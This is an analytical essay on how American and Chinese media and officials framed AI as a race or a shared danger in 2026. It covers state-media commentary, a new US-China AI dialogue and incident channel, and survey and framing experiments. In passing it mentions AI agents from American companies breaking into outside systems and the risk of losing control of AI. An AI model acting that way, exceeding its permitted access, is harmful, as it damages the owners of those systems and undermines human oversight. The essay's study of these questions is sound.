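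The same commentary said that AI "must not become an arena for zero-sum competition". Near the end, it added that risks were multiplying as the industry grew, that the two AI powers should handle them responsibly, and that China was willing to talk on equal terms. Its last sentence promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for holding Chinese companies back. The commentary used the shared-risk, cooperation and containment frames within a few paragraphs.

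English-language readers could get a milder impression from Reuters' *AI is not a ‘monopoly of great powers’, China’s top newspaper says* (2026). It opened with a call for the two countries to manage risk together and covered the charge of double standards, but left out the threat of countermeasures.

People's Daily published its own English version, *Politicizing a technical issue exposes U.S. hegemonic logic* (2026), on 21 September. The same day, *China Daily*'s website carried Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations. Party-state editors evidently saw no conflict between attacking American policy and welcoming talks with American officials.

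On 24 September, the day Trump received Xi at the White House, the Russian state agency Sputnik reposted a Global Times article under the title *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). By then, American politicians and executives were arguing over whether to slow AI development. The Chinese experts in the article said both camps really wanted to contain China. They said companies that asked for a slowdown hoped to stop rivals from catching up, and officials who refused one hoped to stay ahead.

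By that reasoning, no American policy could count as a sincere response to danger. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that "no company will actually slow down". OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of one kind of training, as The Indian Express reported, though this was not an industry-wide slowdown.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said that America always assumes other countries "will do to them what they would do to others", which intelligence officers would call mirror-imaging. Another expert, Li Yong, called talk of runaway AI a "packaged narrative" that protected investors. Eleven days earlier, the newspaper that quoted them had described loss of control as a problem for all humanity.

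The Global Times news report of 14 September appeared on People's Daily's website and then on Sputnik as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). On Sputnik, it could pass for independent Russian criticism. The experts it quoted were more cautious than the headline suggests. Liu Shaoshan, an AI scientist in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, said companies had an incentive to make AI sound more dangerous than it was, but also that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

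*China Daily* went furthest towards cooperation, though its advice was for foreign readers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper's complaint that a safety framework without China "is not quite global", along with its suspicion that American companies were responding to Chinese competition. The article also quotes the newspaper's advice that "China and the US should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", and notes that Chinese regulators, too, had said AI might go beyond human control.

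### What Chinese-language commercial sites published

Commercial portals republished much of the party-state material for mainland readers. Sina carried the Global Times editorial through an account belonging to the newspaper *Beijing Daily*. The portal ifeng, part of the Hong Kong media group Phoenix, posted the full People's Daily commentary at 7.17 on the morning it appeared.

In an article also on ifeng, Hu took the danger more seriously than the editorial did. Hu believed Amodei really wanted to reduce the risks. As evidence that ordinary people shared the worry, Hu described acquaintances who had installed an AI agent called OpenClaw, which Chinese users nickname "lobster". Almost all had put it on a separate computer for fear that it would steal their bank passwords. Hu thought such risks were already appearing inside Anthropic and OpenAI and had forced Amodei to act.

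But Hu also thought Amodei wanted both to prevent a loss of control and to suppress a competitor. Hu wrote that Chinese models were only three to six months behind and far cheaper. He described American AI as an enormous head on a stunted body, while Chinese AI had grown up inside the real economy. Hu concluded that there were "dark things" in Amodei's heart. Bronfenbrenner heard the same judgement of a rival's character in the Soviet Union, although Hu made it after giving a fair account of Amodei's reasons.

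Hu also made a weaker comparison, writing that even Altman had not publicly criticised Chinese open-source models. But Altman's company, OpenAI, had already accused DeepSeek of copying.

On 15 September, Guancha, a commercial news and commentary site in Shanghai with a nationalist reputation, published an article whose headline said the argument for slowing AI had not answered a fundamental question. The article argued that people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down had both forgotten the value of human beings and treated technology as an end in itself. It criticised AI in both countries without taking a side in their rivalry, and it did not warn of catastrophe.

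Chinese-language readers outside the mainland saw more of both sides. The United Daily News summarised Amodei's argument before describing Global Times' attack on it. It also reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's comment came in response to a Reuters journalist, who had asked the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about American claims that Chinese strength in AI could be a security risk. Guo replied that spreading threat narratives served nobody's interests. Reporters' questions thus helped produce the exchange of accusations that newspapers then covered.

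World Journal, a Chinese-language daily in the United States, explained the dispute better than most outlets. It said that a joint effort to reduce the risk of losing control seemed reasonable, but that Amodei had tied the slowdown to export controls and an American lead, and so had made it part of the competition with China. It also noted that foreign media, including Reuters and the *Financial Times*, had remarked on his distrust of China.

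### The same danger on both sides of the argument

Global Times and Amodei both used the shared danger of losing control of AI to support demands on the rival country that suited their own country's industry. Amodei wrote that a slower industry would give safety work time to catch up, but would also shrink America's lead, which he thought China might exploit. He concluded that Washington must slow China as well. The Global Times editorial argued that restrictions on China increase the chance of losing control.

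Neither demand is obviously wrong. Amodei's would leave fewer laboratories at the frontier, which would make an agreement easier to reach and enforce. The Chinese argument is stronger than the editorial made it seem. South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026), a column from early August, reports a warning from researchers at the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which a Fudan University scholar helped to found. They said that splitting the world's AI researchers into camps eroded the standards, tests and evidence needed to manage the technology safely. But a ban on chip sales need not stop scientists from comparing safety tests, so the warning is a stronger argument against visa refusals and broken contacts than against chip controls.

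In *The Race to What?*, an American newsletter essay of 13 September, Bauschard (2026) saw a contradiction in Amodei's case. Amodei feared both that AI could escape human control and that China would dominate the world by leading in AI. Bauschard asked why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. The objection works well against Trump, who wanted only to win, but less well against Amodei, who wanted the lead partly to buy time to make AI controllable. Bauschard was right, though, that Amodei still needed to explain how China would react while America pulled away.

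Hu also wrote that, after the essay appeared, Western media began to claim that Chinese open models were more likely to run out of control than closed American ones because users could alter them. Hu called this nonsense but cited no article. The concern is reasonable, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. But it applies to American open-weight models too, and becomes a threat frame only when a writer treats it as a Chinese problem. Dai Jiarun, Nuwa's co-founder, told the *South China Morning Post* that what a model can do, what it costs to run and what it can access matter more than whether it is open. Dai added that criminals can also exploit powerful closed models.

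### Two names for one dialogue

The Washington summit in late September gave news media in both countries a story about cooperation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by the American news site Axios, reported that new talks would take place by November. CBS News also put the agreement first in its headline, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When the Geneva talks ended in 2024, the Associated Press had led with each side's complaints. American headlines changed this time, when the governments had produced something definite to report.

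AFP later compared the two official statements in an explainer that the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times published as *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Word for the technology | "Super intelligence", which it said both leaders had agreed to use | "AI" |
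| Warnings of accidents | A channel, in similar terms | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

The statements matched on nearly everything except the name of the talks. Trump preferred "super intelligence" as a grander name for AI in general, while researchers usually keep the term for systems that far surpass human ability. An American reader could take the talks to be about machines that do not yet exist. The Chinese name suggested discussions of the technology people already use, and the ministry described the subject of the talks as "risks and benefits". Each government could present the same agreement to its own public in familiar language. This difference in presentation was much smaller than the disagreement over chips.

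Chinese coverage of the dialogue kept this friendlier tone. On 9 October *China Daily*'s Washington correspondent reported on a discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, under the headline *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). As in the coverage of DeepSeek, the paper relied on Americans, but this time they helped make the case for cooperation.

### November in Shenzhen

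Bessent, who in September had ranked the lead over China above every other concern, became the main American voice for the talks. In a speech on 10 November, reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries would warn each other about serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted them to show that they could compete and still lead responsibly.

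Kyle Chan of Brookings explained the change to AFP by saying that Trump's confidence that America was ahead gave him more freedom to approve talks with China. Bessent had made a similar argument in May. Chan still thought an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely.

Reporters then asked how the incident channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. An investor told AFP that the two sides first had to define an incident, which might mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom AFP also quoted, saw the matter as urgent because it was unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack if an American company's agents got into Chinese infrastructure.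 This concern applied the shared-risk frame to a practical problem, and it followed directly from the summer's events.

The chip dispute resurfaced before the leaders met. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. AFP warned in the second paragraph of its explainer on AI safety that the scandal could overshadow the talks.

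Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they had agreed differed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) followed Xinhua in reporting Xi's call to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control. The call appeared in the ninth paragraph, after trade, drugs and telephone fraud, and was reported as Xi's statement rather than an agreement. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on a narrower rule, that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), an Indian report, included both accounts.

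The American version would extend the nuclear agreement that Biden and Xi had reached in Lima to other weapons, which would be a considerable step. The evidence for it was one official's television interview, since Washington had not yet published its own account of the meeting when The Straits Times printed *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That article reported no major breakthrough. The autumn's clearest cooperation story, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), led with the agreement but added in the same sentence that the two countries were competing "for AI supremacy".

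It was unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange due in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two were likely to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

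## Whether the race story displaces the story of shared risk

In the autumn of 2026, journalists covered a new AI safety channel, another dispute over chips and an alleged spy within the same few weeks. Critics of the race story believe that coverage of rivalry usually displaces coverage of the dangers common to both countries, but this criticism combines three different claims.

The claim that the race story displaces the story of shared risk can mean three things. The first is that stories of shared danger make up a shrinking share of AI coverage as race stories take up more of it. The second is that journalists who describe AI as a race leave the danger out of their articles. The third and boldest is that the race story makes readers less worried about the danger, or governments less willing to act on it together. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a newspaper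 could print fewer warnings each year and still frighten its readers more if it moved the remaining ones to the front page.

### The argument for displacement

Most people who argue that the race story displaces the story of shared risk work on AI policy, and they are more concerned with governments than with newspapers. Liu's article in Transformer quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who says the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Liu gives the example of Senator Bernie Sanders, who appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026 and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers like Sanders were playing into the hands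 of a Chinese propaganda campaign.

American race talk may also affect arguments inside China. The researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House published its plan for "winning the race" in July 2025. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but American reporters would rarely hear of such an effect.

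Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China that the "winner-takes all nature" of the AGI race story "hamstrings prospects for global cooperation on AI". A government that expects the first country to reach AGI to win everything is unlikely to accept an agreement that slows it down. They added that American policymakers hear there is little discussion of risk in China, which gives them no reason to look for a partner there.

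In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, writes that once governments treat AI as a contest to win, speed comes first, sharing information becomes politically sensitive, and joint work on risk becomes a lower priority. Mistrust adds another danger. If a faulty AI system disrupts another country's network, the disruption may look like an attack, and a government that already expects hostility has little time to find out whether it was one.

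Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Reporters cannot cover accidents and test results that companies and governments keep to themselves. If they are right, the race itself would reduce coverage of the danger, however journalists described the race.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that leaders were sidelining safety concerns as they competed over AI. A 2026 essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School warned that the race framing, accurate or not, can become self-fulfilling and narrow political choices.

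These arguments rest on experience and logic, not on a count of articles or a test of readers. Xiao also tends to put the burden on Washington. In an essay in the Tsinghua collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" and praises Beijing's openness to dialogue.

The same collection contains some evidence against displacement. Since October 2019 the Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks among experts on AI and international security, and the talks continued despite the chip controls, DeepSeek and the dispute over copying. Xiao's essay, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, also proposed stronger communication between the two countries about major AI incidents. Their governments agreed to set up a channel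 for this in September.

### Rivalry as a reason to talk about danger

Rivalry can also make people notice a danger. In *Promethean Rivalry*, written for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Drexel recalls that protests against nuclear weapons grew into a political force that American leaders had to deal with at home and abroad. People feared nuclear war largely because two hostile countries were building the bombs, so for them the story of the arms race was also a story of shared danger.

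Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who both promoted the AI race, have also written about its dangers. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" over AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

Others cite the danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that if America had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it to spend more time on safety when AI began to improve very fast. He argued that Washington could then oversee an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Amodei used a similar argument in a September 2026 essay to support limits on chip sales.

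Rendall and colleagues find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would not start a war to stop America from reaching superintelligence first. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, although they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for that. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

In Entman's terms, Aschenbrenner takes the problem from the shared-risk frame and the remedy from the race frame. A search for words such as "loss of control" would find the danger in his essay but not his argument that cooperation has to wait until America is ahead. The race story may therefore displace calls for cooperation more easily than warnings of danger, and anyone measuring displacement should count the two separately.

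Drexel, now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the American focus on catastrophic risk in talks with China "counterproductive". He says many developing countries suspect that strict safety rules would keep them from benefiting fully from AI, and that China has encouraged this suspicion. He argues that the focus on risk therefore lets Beijing offer these countries a more hopeful vision, and gives ground to a country whose safety culture he considers worse. He thinks spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own may do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing.

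He accepts that the dangers "demand superpower cooperation" but thinks cooperation is unlikely. He also fears that if the two countries were nearly equal, an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom in standards. He therefore wants Washington to talk less about risks in public and pursue safety diplomacy more discreetly. If officials took that advice, American newspapers would probably report less on shared danger because the government was saying less about it.

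Drexel's description of developing countries' suspicions is plausible, since Xi's 2023 initiative appealed to them. His ranking of the dangers looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when the agents that broke into outside systems came from American companies, and spreading American AI more widely would not have prevented the break-ins.

### A falling share of coverage

The share of AI articles that discuss shared risk can fall while their number rises. In the invented figures below, newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year and 4,000 in a later year.

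| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI articles | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Articles on shared danger | 50 (5%) | 120 (3%) |
| Race articles, if their share stays level | 100 (10%) | 400 (10%) |
| Race articles, if their share doubles | 100 (10%) | 800 (20%) |

Articles on shared risk have more than doubled, from 50 to 120, but their share of AI coverage has fallen from 5% to 3%. People who search for the subject will therefore find more articles, but a person who reads 20 AI articles a month, more or less at random, now sees about seven a year on shared risk, down from about twelve.

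The fall alone would not show that race stories caused it. If the race share stayed at 10%, the extra articles must have been about something else, such as new products, share prices or schools. If the race share doubled, it would be reasonable to suspect displacement, but editors might have lost interest in the danger for other reasons.

The closest real figures are the CSET counts, in which the "killer robots" frame faded after 2015 while the competition frame's share also fell and then levelled off. That pattern resembles the level-share row of the table and suggests that ordinary AI news diluted both frames, at least until 2020. Piper and Pearman's later figures cannot extend the comparison because they do not measure race stories.

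It is unproven that the race story displaces the story of shared risk, and the little evidence from before 2020 points against it. No study appears to have measured coverage of both from 2023 to 2026, when the race and the fear of catastrophe became front-page subjects. There is even less evidence for Chinese newspapers.

### Absence from the same article

Race articles that never mention shared danger, such as the Associated Press and CCTV explainers about DeepSeek, are easy to find. These omissions alone don't show that the race story displaces the risk story, because most articles about any subject leave out most other subjects. Stronger evidence would be that race articles mention the danger less often than chance would predict.

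Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI articles use the race frame and 100 mention shared danger. If the two were unrelated, about 30 articles would contain both. A count of 10 would mean that they appear together less often than chance predicts, and a count of 60 would mean more often. A researcher would also have to compare articles on similar topics, because a report on a fall in technology shares seldom mentions human extinction, even when no Chinese company is involved.

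Some of the best-known articles of 2025 and 2026 cover both the race and the shared risk. The *Wall Street Journal*'s November 2025 report described both the contest and the neglect of safety. In September 2026, American wire stories, *Global Times* and *People's Daily* all discussed the danger of AI alongside the rivalry. Race stories therefore do not always leave out the danger, but they may still tend to, and a count like the one above could settle whether they do.

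Where an article mentions the risks of AI may matter more than whether it mentions them. The Reuters report, for example, put Trump's remark about winning ahead of the warnings, but a program that searches whole articles would still count the report as mentioning the danger.

### Experiments on readers

Measuring an effect on readers takes an experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different things to read and compare their answers. The closest one to this question is a survey experiment with American respondents, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 GovAI chapter by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe.

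All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while the others each read one of three short news articles.

| Article | Message | Person quoted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little or none |
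| Risks of an arms race | The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Support for more military AI fell by 27% |
| Common humanity | The same risk, with a call to use AI for the good of all people | Stephen Hawking | Little or none |

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if America lost some of its advantages.

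On average, the American respondents weakly favoured both racing and cooperating. The correlation between their two answers was −0.05, which is almost no connection, so they did not treat the two as opposites. Reading the nationalist article did not noticeably reduce support for cooperation, which is evidence that the race story does not displace the story of shared risk in readers' minds.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the control group also read an opening sentence saying that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of reading more about the race. If the opening sentence made everyone less willing to cooperate, comparing the groups would not show it. The articles also described the danger as war between the two countries, not loss of control over AI.

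Of the three articles, only Musk's warning clearly moved opinion, and even that result calls for caution. Hawking's article warned of the same catastrophic war but had little effect. The difference could be due to the speaker, the appeal to common humanity or chance. With three articles and two statements, there are six comparisons, so even if no article had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% test of significance. Musk's article also reduced support for military spending without clearly raising support for cooperation.

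A newer American experiment, run in May 2024 and published in 2025, tested longer articles. A control group of 1,330 people read only a definition of AI. Another 829 also read a 426-word mock news article on the benefits of AI, and 877 read a 405-word one on the risks. Both articles covered subjects such as jobs, health care, policing and schools.

On a seven-point scale, the article on benefits raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the article on risks lowered them by 0.80. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits did not reduce it.

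Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested single-sentence messages with pictures and found much smaller effects. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after a positive message and 55% after a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". The comparison is rough, since the two experiments asked different questions in different years, but it suggests that a detailed account of danger persuades people more than a passing mention. If so, one sentence about extinction near the end of a race story may have very little effect on readers.

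The 2024 experiment has a flaw that probably enlarged its effects somewhat. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with their article. The control group had no article, so this left the article groups with more patient people than the control group. People also answered straight after reading, so the results do not show how long the effect lasted.

Neither article mentioned a race with China, so the experiment shows that news about AI's risks can change opinion, but not whether news about a race cancels that change. Testing that would take four groups, which would read about the race, the shared danger, both or neither. If the danger article raised support for joint safety rules by 10 points on its own, but by only 4 when people had also read the race article, the race story would be displacing the story of shared risk. If the gain stayed at 10, readers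 could hold both stories at once. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on American and Chinese AI.

### What surveys of Americans add

Surveys measure the opinions people already hold, whatever they have read. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% of 2,000 Americans surveyed that spring rated American leadership in AI 10 out of 10 for importance, and 72% rated it at least 6. Almost identical shares gave the same ratings for their concern about China becoming the leader.

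RAND concluded that Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. The survey answers do not quite show that, because the questions did not cover what people would give up for the lead, and people can call many things very important when they do not have to choose among them.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports polls in which voters weighed stricter AI rules against American competitiveness. Swartz works for the polling firm Change Research, which surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 poll, a majority wanted both to keep America's lead and to slow China down, and a majority also preferred stricter rules even if American companies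 became less competitive.

In the firm's February 2026 poll of 1,741 voters, 70% expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Within that group, 43% expected a change for the worse and 25% a change for the better. Support for rules may therefore come from worries about work and privacy as much as from fear of catastrophe.

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important for America to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. Pew and RAND used different scales. Pew's results look less emphatic, but the 77% who thought leadership at least somewhat important is close to RAND's 72%.

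Americans also doubt that they are ahead. Thirty-six per cent told Pew Research Center that China was more advanced, 12% named the United States and 33% were not sure. Even before DeepSeek, 52% of respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, against 46% for American research. Zhang and Dafoe thought that stories about China catching up could be the cause but did not test this.

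A survey cannot show how much the news shaped these answers, because its respondents were not randomly assigned to read race stories. Pew Research Center found that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older people read more newspapers, but they also remember the Cold War, and either could help explain the gap. People who already worry about China may also choose to read more about it.

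A poll question that includes the phrase "even if it means falling behind" also frames AI development as a race. To measure the effect of this wording, a pollster could ask a random half of the sample about stricter rules alone, and the other half about stricter rules that might give China the lead. The difference between the two halves' answers would be a framing effect.

In the surveys, voters who want America to lead in AI also want stricter rules, so the race story has not eliminated their concern about safety. The surveys cannot show whether these voters would be more concerned without the race story.

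### Respondents in China

Less is known about Chinese readers. Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 for *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. Of these students, 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.7% agreed.

The students were hopeful about AI. Eighty per cent thought it would do more good than harm, and 43% opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems, against 35% in favour. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with aims that conflict with human ones came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race.

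It would be wrong to blame the race story for this lack of fear. American adults had also ranked AI last among similar causes of extinction in a 2023 poll. When the students chose from a list of only AI dangers, extinction received the second-most first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Their belief in cooperation also seems to depend little on fear of catastrophe, which suggests that the ideas of cooperation and shared danger can gain or lose strength independently in readers' minds, as they can in newspapers.

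Corvino and Li caution that students at two elite universities in Beijing do not represent the country. The students also gave their WeChat accounts to receive a small payment, so some may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. The question about cooperation was one of two with political implications, and on both the majority's answer matched the government's position. Corvino and Li note that public survey data on Chinese views of AI are rare. Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that they planned to ask Chinese respondents about cooperation.

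Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) compare the US and Chinese publics directly in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. A polling company surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. The policies favoured either innovation or safety, gave control to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

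Respondents across the seven countries chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time).

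People in the other five countries preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, which is hard to reconcile with the students' belief in cooperation. People who constantly hear about a rival might well become wary of sharing control with it. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest instead that people in the two leading AI countries may simply be protecting a strong national position, as they do in trade. The experiment varied policies, not news stories, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. The policies covered workplaces, policing and war, but not the loss of control over AI.

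How this coverage affects readers remains an open question in both countries. In America, experiments show that warnings can change opinion, and surveys show that people want both to lead in AI and to keep it safe. In China, even basic data on public opinion is scarce, and an experiment that gave Chinese readers different stories about American AI would be new.

### Effects on policy

The evidence is better for governments, because officials state their reasons in public. David Sacks defended the cancellation of Biden's safety-testing order by pointing to China, and Trump responded to the warnings of September 2026 by citing the need to win. Samm Sacks, the researcher who was in Shanghai, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If that is right, supporters of safety rules could also invoke China, but in most recorded cases people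 have invoked it against such rules.

It is harder to know what these officials would have done without the race story. David Sacks had invested in several technology companies and had his own reasons to want fewer rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 after a campaign against it that invoked China, but his main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. Most senior officials belong to that group, so some of the gap between public opinion and policy might exist even without a rival.

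Cooperation between the two governments has been slow but has not disappeared. Drexel, who thinks catastrophic risk has received too much emphasis, calls it the most pronounced area of AI diplomacy between the two countries in recent years. According to Sun Chenghao's essay in the Tsinghua collection, both sides said after their leaders met in Busan in 2025 that they would continue to cooperate on AI. Even so, the official dialogue lapsed between 2024 and 2026. Race talk may have helped cause the gap, but the change of president in Washington is an equally simple explanation. The case that the race story displaces shared risk is therefore stronger for US safety rules, which officials openly cite China as a reason to reject, than for talks between the two governments.
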